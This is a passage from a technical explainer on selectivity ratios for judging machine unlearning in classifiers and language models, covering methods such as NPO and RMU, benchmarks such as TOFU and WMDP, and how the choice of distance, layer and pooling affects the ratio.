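# Selectivity Ratios for Evaluating Machine Unlearning

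## What is unlearning, and why look inside the model to judge it?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen data or knowledge and keeps the rest. Privacy laws in the European Union and California let people demand the deletion of their data, and language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text. They can also reproduce passages from copyrighted books, and the knowledge of laboratory biology that makes a model useful to students may also help a would-be bioterrorist. The straightforward remedy is to train a new model without the unwanted data, but for a large language model this costs far too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore edit the trained model, which is much cheaper, and then have to check whether the edit worked.

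A selectivity ratio is one tool for judging unlearning. It compares how much the model changes internally on material it should forget with how much it changes on material it should keep.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the problem in the usual way in *Negative Preference Optimization*. A developer has trained an *original model* on a dataset $D$ and wants to remove the influence of one part of it, the *forget set* $D_f$. The rest of $D$ is the *retain set* $D_r$. Training from scratch on $D_r$ alone would produce the *retrained model*, which is the standard of true removal because the forget set never influenced it. The developer instead trains the original model a little further, hoping that the result, the *unlearned model*, behaves like the retrained one.

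Some retain material is harder to protect than the rest. A *neighbouring domain* is retain material close in subject to the forget set, such as general biology when the forget set is hazardous virology. An imprecise edit will usually damage the model's knowledge of general biology before it damages knowledge of an unrelated subject, such as medieval history.

### Removing records and removing a domain

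"Unlearning" covers two different aims. One is to remove the influence of particular records, such as every document about a person who has asked for deletion. The forget set is then an exact list, and the model retrained without it is well defined, even if training it would be too expensive.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a test of record removal in which producing the retrained model takes little compute. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned language models on all of them. Since the authors are invented, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retrained model is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

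TOFU scores an unlearned model in two ways. "Model utility" combines results on the other fictitious authors, real authors and general world facts, which are increasingly distant from the forget set. "Forget quality" compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. For each forget question, TOFU divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. A statistical test then checks whether these ratios resemble the retrained model's. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

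In other cases the developer wants to remove knowledge of a whole hazardous domain, whichever documents it came from. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for this. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 four-way multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Because publishing dangerous questions would spread the knowledge the test is meant to help remove, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. For example, they cover reverse genetics but not a recipe for smallpox. After unlearning, a model should score about 25%, the same as random guessing, but still answer basic biology questions correctly, such as what mitochondria do.

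Here the forget set is only a sample of the domain to be unlearned. For biology, Li and colleagues collected the research papers on which the WMDP questions are based, and the unlearning method never trains on the questions themselves. The hope is that unlearning the sample will also remove knowledge of the rest of the domain.

Retraining a clean model is usually impractical in this setting. A developer would have to find every relevant passage among trillions of words of web text, decide which virology is hazardous and which is ordinary textbook material, and then pay for the whole training run again. Even that model might infer some of the missing material from the remaining text. So evaluators of domain removal mostly compare the unlearned model with the original, the two models they have. A selectivity ratio needs only those two, which explains much of its appeal and several of its weaknesses.

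### Layers and representations

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, called a vector, from the layer below, transforms it and passes a new vector to the layer above. The vector that a layer produces for an input is the input's *representation* at that layer. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. The network produces its output only at the top, where it turns the last representation into a score for each class in an image classifier, or a probability for each possible next token in a language model.

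Unlearning methods differ in what their training loss targets. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation target the model's output, while RMU targets the representation at an intermediate layer.

**Gradient ascent** is ordinary training in reverse. Training normally raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Gradient ascent lowers that probability on the forget set, by minimising

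$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

But this quantity has no lower bound, and a model that already gives the forget text a negligible probability still receives a full-sized update at the next step. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon becomes useless on other tasks and starts to produce gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

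**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** is their repair. It replaces the loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ a positive constant. Write $r$ for the fraction inside the brackets. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. That weight is 1 at the start, when the two models agree and $r=1$, and it shrinks towards 0 as the model's probability for the forget text falls. The push fades once it has done its work. As $\beta$ approaches 0 the weight stays at 1, and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

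**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU)**, which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, ignores the output altogether. It picks one layer and adds up two terms. Let $h_t(x)$ be the original model's vector at that layer for token $t$ of a text $x$ with $L_x$ tokens, and $h'_t(x)$ the vector from the model under training. The forget term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert h'_t(x) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\rVert_2^2\right],$$

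and the retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert h'_t(x) - h_t(x) \right\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$. Every token of every forget text has the same meaningless target, $c\mathbf{u}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the target's size. Activations on retain texts should not change. Li and colleagues think the damage comes more from the size of the activations than from their direction, since later layers cannot easily process such large vectors. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, they used layer 7 and updated weights only in layers 5 to 7, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1200$.

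RMU's retain term is an average squared distance between the two models' representations of retain data. This is very close to the denominator of a selectivity ratio, so RMU directly optimizes part of what the ratio measures.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Among the neighbouring MMLU subjects, college biology fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, but virology fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, which is about chance. Li and colleagues count the virology drop as a defect because they wanted the model to keep introductory virology. The drop is almost invisible in the average over all subjects.

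Newer unlearning methods are still compared with NPO and RMU. On TOFU, *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) reports an average forget quality of -3.29 for NPO, -3.30 for RMU and -2.07 for its own method (higher is closer to the retrained model). NPO and RMU score almost the same, although NPO trains on output probabilities and RMU on vectors in the middle of the network.

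### What output accuracy misses

Most evaluations of unlearning look only at outputs: accuracy on the forget set should fall and accuracy on the retain set should hold. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how little is needed to satisfy both demands. They worked with image classifiers, which split neatly into two parts. A feature mapping $\phi$ turns an image into a vector, and a final linear classifier with one weight vector per class turns that vector into scores:

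$$f(x) = W\phi(x) + b.$$

Their main network was ResNet-18, a standard image model, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made the network forget one whole class, repeated this for each of the ten classes, and averaged the results. They ran each of seven unlearning methods in two versions, one that could update the whole network and one that could update only the final classifier. In the classifier-only version, $\phi$ stays frozen, so every image's representations are identical to those in the original model.

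Gao and colleagues also trained a *linear probe* after full-model unlearning. They froze the features, trained a new linear classifier on them using labelled images from all the classes, and measured how well it recognised the supposedly forgotten class. The table shows accuracies in per cent for four of the seven methods.

| Model or method | Full model: forget | Full model: retain | Classifier only: forget | Classifier only: retain | Probe on full model: forget |
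|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.98 | 93.98 | – | – | 94.02 |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 94.74 | – | – | 77.35 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.93 | 0.00 | 93.39 | 92.49 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 93.19 | 0.00 | 93.38 | 92.57 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 91.37 | 0.00 | 93.12 | 74.79 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 92.85 | 0.00 | 93.08 | 67.09 |

The classifier-only versions look slightly better than the full ones when judged by output accuracy. Across all seven methods, they left at most 0.01% accuracy on the forgotten class and at least 93.08% on the others. The pattern has exceptions in harder settings. When the task was to forget three classes, the classifier-only version of a method that projects out directions in the features left 68.45% accuracy on the forgotten classes. The full version also failed, leaving 57.43%.

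The explanation is geometric. In a thoroughly trained classifier, the features of each class cluster tightly around their mean, and the class's weight vector points along that mean. Gao and colleagues prove that if the features stay fixed, a gradient-ascent style of unlearning reverses the forgotten class's weight vector and leaves the others mostly aligned with their class means. A network that has unlearned aeroplanes this way still groups pictures of them together, but the weight vector no longer maps that group to the answer "aeroplane".

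High probe accuracy is weak evidence by itself that a model retains a trace of the forgotten class, so the probe results need more careful reading than the paper's title suggests. A probe recognises the forgotten class 92.49% of the time after random-label unlearning, but it also does so 77.35% of the time on the retrained model, which never trained on that class. Features learned from other classes, such as cats and lorries, are good enough to separate aeroplanes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, probe accuracy is even higher on the retrained model (85.20%) than on the original (75.00%). The evidence for a leftover trace therefore has to come from comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one. The classifier-only result does not depend on how probe accuracy is interpreted, because that method leaves the features unchanged by construction, and output accuracy does not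 reveal this.

Language models have no single weight vector for virology that someone could flip, so this does not carry over literally, and Gao and colleagues leave language models to future work. But language models with similar scores can also differ internally. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a close relative of RMU on Zephyr-7B with different target directions. Pushing forget texts along a random direction cut WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 25.6%, while pushing them along a direction associated with truthful answers cut it to 28.2%. The two models' MMLU scores were one point apart. A random direction in a space with so many dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any given concept, so training had moved the forget representations to quite different places in two models with nearly the same scores.

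Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, make the general point that a model can match the retrained model's outputs on every example and still have different representations. They also distinguish two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The distance between the unlearned model and the original measures how much the model changed, but only a comparison with retrained models can show whether it changed as true removal would have changed it.

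A selectivity ratio compares the unlearned model with the original by dividing the distance its representations moved on the forget set by the distance they moved on the retain set. This helps show whether unlearning changed the representations mainly where the developer wanted or changed everything at once. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) contrasts forget and retain data differently. It defines a "selectivity" score at each layer as the drop in how well a linear classifier can separate forget from retain examples, minus the drop in accuracy on the retain classes.

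## How is a selectivity ratio defined and calculated?

Researchers have not agreed on one definition of a selectivity ratio, and the name itself is not standard. The idea behind it is simple all the same. Write $F$ for a sample of the forget set and $R$ for a sample of the retain set, which leaves $D_f$ and $D_r$ free to stand for the shifts on those samples. Then

$$S = \frac{D_f}{D_r}.$$

The selectivity ratio is $D_f / D_r$, where $D_f$ is the distance between the original and unlearned models' representations of the forget set $F$, and $D_r$ is the corresponding distance for the retain set $R$. A ratio of 1 means unlearning moved both sets' representations equally far, while a ratio of 12 means it moved the forget representations twelve times as far as the retain ones.

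The closest published measure is the drift ratio that Kaleem examined in *Compared to What?* (2026). Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of invented people and then tried to make the models forget 48 of those people. The drift ratio divides the relative change in the representations for these 48 by the relative change for 48 control people whom the models never learned about. Kaleem tested a rule that counts an edit as specific if the ratio is at least 1.5. The drift ratio differs slightly from $S$ because its denominator measures how far the edit disturbs prompts of the same form, not knowledge that someone wants to keep.

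### From two models to one number

The calculation needs no labels and no further training, only a pass of each model over the same texts.

1. Choose texts that the unlearning method did not train on. RMU's loss holds representations in place on its own retain texts, so $D_r$ will probably be lower on those than on fresh ones. Record removal leaves no spare forget data, because the forget set is an exact list, but an evaluator can reword the records. Kaleem taught each fact with six sentence templates and used different ones for the paraphrased questions.
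2. Choose a layer, or several.
3. Choose how to pool the tokens, that is, how to turn a text's many vectors into one. An evaluator can average them, keep only the last one, or skip pooling and compare the two models token by token.
4. Run the original model and the unlearned model on the same texts, and store the vectors $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$ for each text $x$.
5. Compute the distance on each sample. If the distance $d$ compares one pair of vectors at a time, average over the texts:

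$$D_f = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F} d\big(h(x), h'(x)\big), \qquad D_r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d\big(h(x), h'(x)\big).$$

6. Divide $D_f$ by $D_r$.

The evaluator averages the distances within each set before dividing because a forget text doesn't naturally correspond to any particular retain text. Some distances compare whole sets of vectors instead of pairs, so they produce $D_f$ and $D_r$ without averaging. The evaluator has to use the same distance for both.

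### Four ways to combine the two shifts

Suppose the shift is 0.60 on the forget set and 0.05 on the retain set. The ratio is then 12. An evaluator could also report the difference, the natural logarithm of the ratio, or a normalised contrast, which is the difference divided by the sum. The first row of the table gives all four for this example. The other rows, also invented, show where the four forms diverge.

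| $D_f$ | $D_r$ | Ratio $D_f/D_r$ | Difference $D_f-D_r$ | Log ratio $\ln(D_f/D_r)$ | Contrast $(D_f-D_r)/(D_f+D_r)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0.55 | 2.48 | 0.85 |
| 0.006 | 0.0005 | 12 | 0.0055 | 2.48 | 0.85 |
| 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.083 | −0.55 | −2.48 | −0.85 |

The ratio does not reflect the absolute size of the shifts. In the second row, both shifts are a hundredth of those in the first, so unlearning has barely changed the model, but the ratio is still 12. The difference does reflect size, but it can look good despite heavy damage to the retain set. The third row has the same difference as the first, but its retain shift is 19 times as large.

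The log ratio and the contrast, $(S-1)/(S+1)$, express the ratio $S$ on other scales. Both rank methods in the same order as $S$, and like $S$, neither measures absolute size. The log ratio is better for averaging. If one layer has a ratio of 12 and another a ratio of 1/12, the mean ratio is about 6, which looks like strong selectivity, whereas the mean log ratio is zero. The contrast stays between −1 and 1, which is convenient for a chart, but it compresses high values, so ratios of 12, 120 and 1,200 become 0.85, 0.98 and 0.998.

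A small denominator also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in the retain shift. If the retain shift were 0.03 instead of 0.05, the ratio would rise from 12 to 20, while the difference would rise only from 0.55 to 0.57. It is therefore worth reporting $D_f$ and $D_r$ alongside any summary, since a reader can calculate all four forms from the pair but cannot recover the pair from the ratio.

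Scores built on a model's answers run into the same trouble. *Learning What to Forget*, a 2026 paper on unlearning in language models, uses a difference. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) defines forget quality (FQ) as the fractional fall in the worst-case score that a judge gives the model's answers on the forget set. Retain degradation (RD) is the fractional fall in the average score on the retain set. The combined score is

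$$\text{UQ} = \max(0,\ \text{FQ} - \text{RD}).$$

A method with FQ of 0.60 and RD of 0.05 scores 0.55, the same as a method with FQ of 0.95 that has lost 40% of the retain performance. Because the score has a floor at zero, every method whose damage outweighs its forgetting also ties for last place.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* uses a ratio instead. Its efficiency score divides the drop in forget accuracy by the product of the drops in test accuracy and retain accuracy:

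$$\text{UES} = \frac{\text{UA}_o - \text{UA}_u}{(\text{TA}_o - \text{TA}_u)(\text{RA}_o - \text{RA}_u)},$$

where UA, TA and RA are accuracy on the forget, test and retain data, and $o$ and $u$ mark the original and the unlearned model. Take a method that cuts forget accuracy by 90 points, test accuracy by 2 and retain accuracy by 1. It scores 45. If retain accuracy falls by only 0.1 the score leaps to 450, and if retain accuracy rises by 0.1 the score is −450, although the model has got better. A rise on both test and retain data makes the product positive again, so a gain of one point on each scores exactly the same as a loss of one point on each. Distances cannot be negative, so $S$ avoids the sign problem, but it shares the explosion near zero.

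None of the four forms has a natural unit of "enough". One remedy is to compare each shift with the shift that true removal would cause. Yong and colleagues do this separately for forget and retain samples. With $\theta_o$, $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ for the original, unlearned and retrained models, their relative shift on a sample $A$ is

$$R^A = \frac{\lVert \Delta^A_{\theta_o \to \theta_u}\rVert}{\lVert \Delta^A_{\theta_o \to \theta_r}\rVert}.$$

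A value of 1 means that unlearning moved the representations as far as retraining did, though perhaps in another direction. Dividing the forget value by the retain value gives the selectivity ratio of unlearning divided by that of retraining. If retraining had a ratio of 4, an unlearning method with a ratio of 12 would score 3, meaning its changes are three times as concentrated on the forget data as those of retraining. This calculation requires a retrained model, which developers of large language models seldom have.

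*Not Every Change Is Necessary* (2026) measures only retain movement. It takes the displacement within a subspace, a limited set of directions, to which retain performance is sensitive, and divides it by the size of the original model's representations. A recovery step after unlearning generally reduced this displacement and left forgetting largely unchanged. A large $D_f$ therefore does not always require a large $D_r$, and a developer may be able to raise the ratio by adding a recovery step.

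### The layer-wise selectivity score

The selectivity score in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* measures what a linear classifier can read from the representations, not how far they have moved. It takes the loss of separability between forget and retain images and subtracts the loss of accuracy (ACC) among the retain classes alone. Separability is an AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random forget image above a random retain image, so 0.5 is guessing. At layer $\ell$ the score is

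$$\text{Selectivity}_\ell = \left(\text{AUC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{forget},\ell} - \text{AUC}^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{forget},\ell}\right) - \left(\text{ACC}^{\text{original}}_{\text{retain},\ell} - \text{ACC}^{\text{unlearned}}_{\text{retain},\ell}\right).$$

If unlearning lowers the AUC from 0.95 to 0.70 and retain accuracy from 90% to 88%, the score is 25 minus 2, or 23 percentage points.

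The layer-wise score can disagree sharply with $S$. If an edit merely rotated all the representations at a layer, $D_f$ and $D_r$ could both be large, but a freshly trained linear classifier would do as well as before, so the layer-wise score would be about zero. Because the score is a difference, different pairs of losses can also produce the same value. For example, an AUC loss of 43 points and a retain loss of 20 also give 23. The two losses are also on different scales. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 but an accuracy of 11% among nine retain classes, so there is no strong reason to treat a point of AUC as equivalent to a point of accuracy.

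The paper introduces the score together with an unlearning method, DAMP. For each class to be forgotten, DAMP takes the mean feature vector at a layer and subtracts the part that the means of the retain classes can account for. It then edits the next layer's weights, without gradient training, so that they respond less to the direction that remains. On a five-layer convolutional network that had to forget the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, the paper describes the existing methods' scores as weak, near zero or negative. DAMP's scores were clearly higher and closer to those of the retrained network.

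Logit masking helps show what the score adds to accuracy. It blocks the forgotten classes at the output and leaves every representation unchanged, so its selectivity is zero at every layer by construction. Yet when the five-layer network had to forget two CIFAR-10 classes, masking cut forget accuracy to 0% and kept retain accuracy at 93.04%, the highest of any method compared. DAMP kept 90.34%, and the retrained network reached 92.94%. DAMP's advantage is therefore in its internal representations, and it sometimes comes with a loss of retain accuracy. When the same network had to forget 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, DAMP reduced retain accuracy from 54.78% to 34.68%.

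DAMP's high scores are also somewhat circular. DAMP edits a layer more strongly when a linear classifier separates forget from retain images well at that layer, and the score rises when that same separability falls. Targeting separability is a sensible design, but it gives DAMP an advantage on this score over methods designed for other goals.

Unlearning need not remove all separability, because a linear probe can pick out the forgotten class even in a retrained network, as Gao and colleagues found. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, measured the effect on the last features of ResNet-18. The AUC was 0.992 for the original network and 0.977 for the retrained one on CIFAR-10, and 0.981 and 0.956 on CIFAR-100. True removal therefore lowers the AUC at that layer by only about 1.5 to 2.5 points. An unlearned network that lost 30 points there could have high layer-wise selectivity,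 but it would be further from the retrained network than one that lost 2. The score is best compared with the retrained model's score, as in the paper's own plots, rather than maximized.

### Selectivity of a component before any edit

Muizz and colleagues also use "selectivity" for a property of a single channel, one of the 512 features that the last block of ResNet-18 produces. Write $a_f$ for a channel's average activation on the forget class and $a_r$ for its average on the retain classes. Its selectivity is then

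$$\rho = \frac{a_f - a_r}{a_f + a_r}.$$

The formula is the same normalised contrast, applied to different inputs. A channel with $\rho = 1$ responds only to the forget class, and one with $\rho = 0$ responds equally to the forget class and the comparison data. Because $\rho$ is calculated before any weights are edited, it describes the original model and does not measure the effect of unlearning.

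The ratio helps identify which channels to weaken. The UnAct method ranks channels by their activation on the forget images, weakens the connections into and out of the top ones, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. Because UnAct does not use the retain set, Muizz and colleagues checked whether the channels it selects are specific to the forgotten class. For the most active quarter of the channels, they measured $\rho$ and the share of each set's total activation that those channels carry.

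| Dataset | Classes | Mean $\rho$ | Share of forget activation | Share of retain activation | Ratio of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.574 | 83.7% | 19.1% | 4.38 |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 0.414 | 74.6% | 23.4% | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.298 | 64.0% | 25.2% | 2.54 |

With more classes, each channel is used for more of them. On CIFAR-100, the selected quarter of channels carries 25.2% of the retain activation, about the same as an average quarter. So although these channels respond more strongly to the forget class, weakening them harms the retain classes roughly as much as weakening channels at random.

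The results only partly support using $\rho$ to predict collateral damage. When Muizz and colleagues made five deletion requests in a row, retain accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.2% after the first request to 96.6% after the fifth, while on CIFAR-100 it fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. But the largest fall was on CIFAR-20, from 85.1% to 70.1%, although its channels are more selective than those of CIFAR-100. UnAct ran 20 rounds per request on CIFAR-20 and only one on CIFAR-100. Collateral damage depends on how much of the layer a method edits as well as how selective the layer is.

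The component with the highest ratio can be the wrong one to edit. *RepSelect* (2026) examines directions inside layer 10 of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using the WMDP biology data. Along the directions in which the forget texts vary most, their variance is 3.6 to 4.3 times that of the retain texts. Along those in which they vary least, it is only 1.3 to 1.4 times. The ratio therefore favours editing the first group, but RepSelect edits the second. The retain texts also vary most along the first group, roughly four times as much per direction in the Qwen model, so editing there would disturb a lot of retained material. As in the second row of the earlier table, the ratio doesn't measure how much retained material an edit could damage.

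One way around this is to score size and selectivity together. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents a model's activations with a few active features at a time. It scores each feature on both how strongly it activates on the target material and how much more it activates there than on background text. Suppressing the high-scoring features generally preserved more retain probability for the same amount of forgetting. The ranking was unreliable for individual features, partly because the score leaves out the direction in which a feature pushes the activations.

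### Shifts between models and distances between domains

The formulas that produce $D_f$ can also measure how far apart two subjects lie inside a single model. The difference is in what goes into them. For a distance $d$ between clouds of vectors,

$$\text{shift} = d\big(\{h(x): x \in F\},\ \{h'(x): x \in F\}\big),$$

$$\text{separation} = d\big(\{h(x): x \in F\},\ \{h(x): x \in R\}\big).$$

The shift compares two models on the same data, whereas the separation compares two sets of data in the same model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) measures separation for three pairs of domains: forget and retain, forget and adjacent, and retain and adjacent. For each pair, it takes 1,024 examples, averages each example's final-layer vectors and scales the result to length 1. It then compares the two sets of vectors using three distances, two of which (maximum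 mean discrepancy and sliced Wasserstein distance) would work equally well for measuring a shift. It also reports the log ratio of a model's separation to a baseline model's separation. A log ratio of 2.48 there would mean that two subjects were twelve times as far apart as in the baseline model, not that one had moved twelve times as far as the other.

The two quantities can behave quite differently. If unlearning adds the same vector to every representation, both shifts may be large and the separation will not change at all. There is a limit in the other direction. For any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, with separation $G$ before unlearning and $G'$ after it,

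$$|G' - G| \le D_f + D_r.$$

If the separation grows from 0.3 to 0.8, the two shifts must add up to at least 0.5, but we can't tell from this which domain moved. The same increase could occur because only the forget cloud moved by 0.5, which is perfectly selective, or because only the retain cloud moved by 0.5, which gives a selectivity ratio of zero.

Separation may still be informative about unlearning. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) measures it by dividing the typical distance within each set by the distance between the sets, so a low value means that target and retained data lie well apart. Across two language models and two unlearning methods, the combination with the lowest value reproduced the least of the target text, and the one with the highest value reproduced the most. Four combinations are too few to establish much, and the result does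 not make separation a measure of selectivity.

The word "shift" also has more than one meaning. In *RULER* (2026), "representation shift" is the change in the forget records' cosine similarity to the retrained model. It is negative when unlearning moves the representations further from the retrained model's, whereas $D_f$ can never be negative. Readers therefore have to check which models and data were used to calculate a reported shift.

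### How the layer and the pooling can change the ranking

In some of Kaleem's experiments, whether the ratio exists depends on the layer chosen. Some models underwent NPO with their lower blocks frozen (a block is one of the repeated units of a language model, treated here as a layer). The frozen blocks are identical before and after NPO, so both shifts there are zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. At the last block of Qwen3, one partly frozen model had a drift ratio of 1.60, which passes the 1.5 rule. Ordinary NPO, which could change every block, had ratios of only 1.04 to 1.24, and RMU had 2.9 to 3.4. The partly frozen model therefore ranks above ordinary NPO at the last block but cannot be ranked at the frozen blocks.

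The same experiments include LEACE, a formula that erases all the information about a concept that a linear classifier could use. Its ratio ranged from 1.08 to 1.40, depending on the layer. That range overlaps with NPO's, so which method has the higher ratio could depend on which layer someone measures.

An invented example makes a full reversal easy to see. Method A edits early layers and method B edits late ones.

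| | Method A: $D_f$, $D_r$ | Method A: ratio | Method B: $D_f$, $D_r$ | Method B: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 0.60, 0.05 | 12 | 0.02, 0.01 | 2 |
| Layer 28 | 0.90, 0.45 | 2 | 0.80, 0.10 | 8 |

At layer 10, A looks far more selective because B has barely acted yet. By layer 28, the small disturbance that A caused on the retain set has grown through the network, and B looks more selective. Neither layer is the correct one to measure, but a curve over all layers would show both results, while measuring at a single layer tends to favor whichever method acts there. RMU is the clearest example because it trains directly for a small retain shift at its chosen layer. Measuring $S$ only at that layer gives RMU an advantage that may not last to the output.

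Pooling can hide movement because shifts in opposite directions cancel when vectors are averaged. Suppose a text has two tokens, each represented by two coordinates. Method A moves both tokens by $(0.3, 0)$. Method B moves one by $(0.5, 0)$ and the other by $(-0.5, 0)$. Suppose also that the retain shift is 0.05 for both methods, regardless of how the evaluator pools.

If the evaluator measures each token's shift separately, the average forget shift is 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, so the ratios are 6 and 10 and B scores higher. If the evaluator averages the vectors first, A's shift is still 0.3, but B's two movements cancel, so its shift is zero and the ratios are 6 and 0. The distance between averaged vectors can never exceed the average distance between the separate vectors, and the two are equal only when all the tokens move in the same direction. RMU pushes every forget token towards the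 same target, so cancellation should reduce its measured shift less than that of a method whose loss doesn't specify a direction.

Using only the last token's vector avoids the cancellation but leaves out everything that happened earlier in the text. Whether that is reasonable depends on the unlearning method. When Kaleem applied RMU, the steering loss covered only the last token of the prompt and the answer, because a version that covered every token had failed. Last-token pooling therefore measures the shift where the loss was applied. Averaging over a long prompt would include many positions that the loss didn't target, and would probably give a smaller forget shift for the same model.

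*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* also scales each pooled vector to length 1, which removes any change in length from the measurement. If an edit doubled the length of every forget vector but left the directions unchanged, the measured shift would be zero. This matters for RMU in particular because Li and colleagues suspect that the size of the activations causes most of the damage.

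## How do the distance and the sample affect the ratio?

Changing the distance can raise a ratio from 12 to 144, even with the same models and texts. With a small sample of texts, either number can be far from the value a larger sample would give.

The evaluator has $n$ texts, and $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the original and unlearned models' vectors for text $i$, each with $p$ numbers. The $n$ vectors from one model form a cloud of points in $p$-dimensional space. Some distances compare each point's old and new positions, while others compare only the two clouds as wholes.

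### Five distances

The simplest choice is the mean displacement, which averages how far each text moved:

$$d_{\text{disp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h'_i - h_i \rVert_2.$$

The mean displacement detects any movement of any text, but it does not show whether the texts moved the same way or scattered, and it counts a harmless rotation of the whole layer as a large shift. Using the root mean square of the distances instead gives more weight to outliers. If one text in a hundred moves by 10 and the rest don't move, the mean displacement is 0.1 but the root mean square is 1.

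The Fréchet distance summarises each cloud by its mean ($\mu$ for the original model, $\mu'$ for the unlearned one) and its covariance matrix ($\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$), which records how the cloud spreads in every direction. It then compares the summaries:

$$d_{\text{Fr}}^2 = \lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma + \Sigma' - 2(\Sigma\Sigma')^{1/2}\right),$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This detects a cloud that moves, widens or tilts. It misses anything that leaves the mean and the covariance alone, such as one round cluster splitting into several that together have the same overall spread.

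Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function $k$ that measures how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they separate. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, give the squared distance as

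$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(h_i, h_j)] + \mathbb{E}[k(h'_i, h'_j)] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(h_i, h'_j)],$$

where $i$ and $j$ are different texts. The distance is large when vectors resemble others from the same model more than they resemble vectors from the other model. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it detects every difference between clouds.

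With a limited number of texts, MMD detects some differences much better than others. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) found that MMD was the best of several distances at detecting smooth ripples in a flat distribution, but it often missed a small, narrow bump on a decaying curve, which other distances detected better. An edit that affects only a small part of the forget set is more like the bump, so MMD may miss it.

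The bandwidth $\gamma$ also affects the ratio. If $\gamma$ is very large, MMD² approaches $2\lVert\mu'-\mu\rVert^2/\gamma^2$ and depends only on the means. A common rule sets $\gamma$ to the median distance between points. When Bounliphone and colleagues compare two MMDs, they average the two medians and use that one bandwidth for both. A selectivity ratio also needs a single bandwidth, since separate ones would measure the forget and retain shifts on different scales.

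The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both clouds onto a random direction $\omega$, sorts the projected values in each cloud and compares them in order, smallest with smallest and largest with largest. Repeating this over many directions gives

$$d_{\text{SW}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a'_{(i)} - a_{(i)}\right)^2\right],$$

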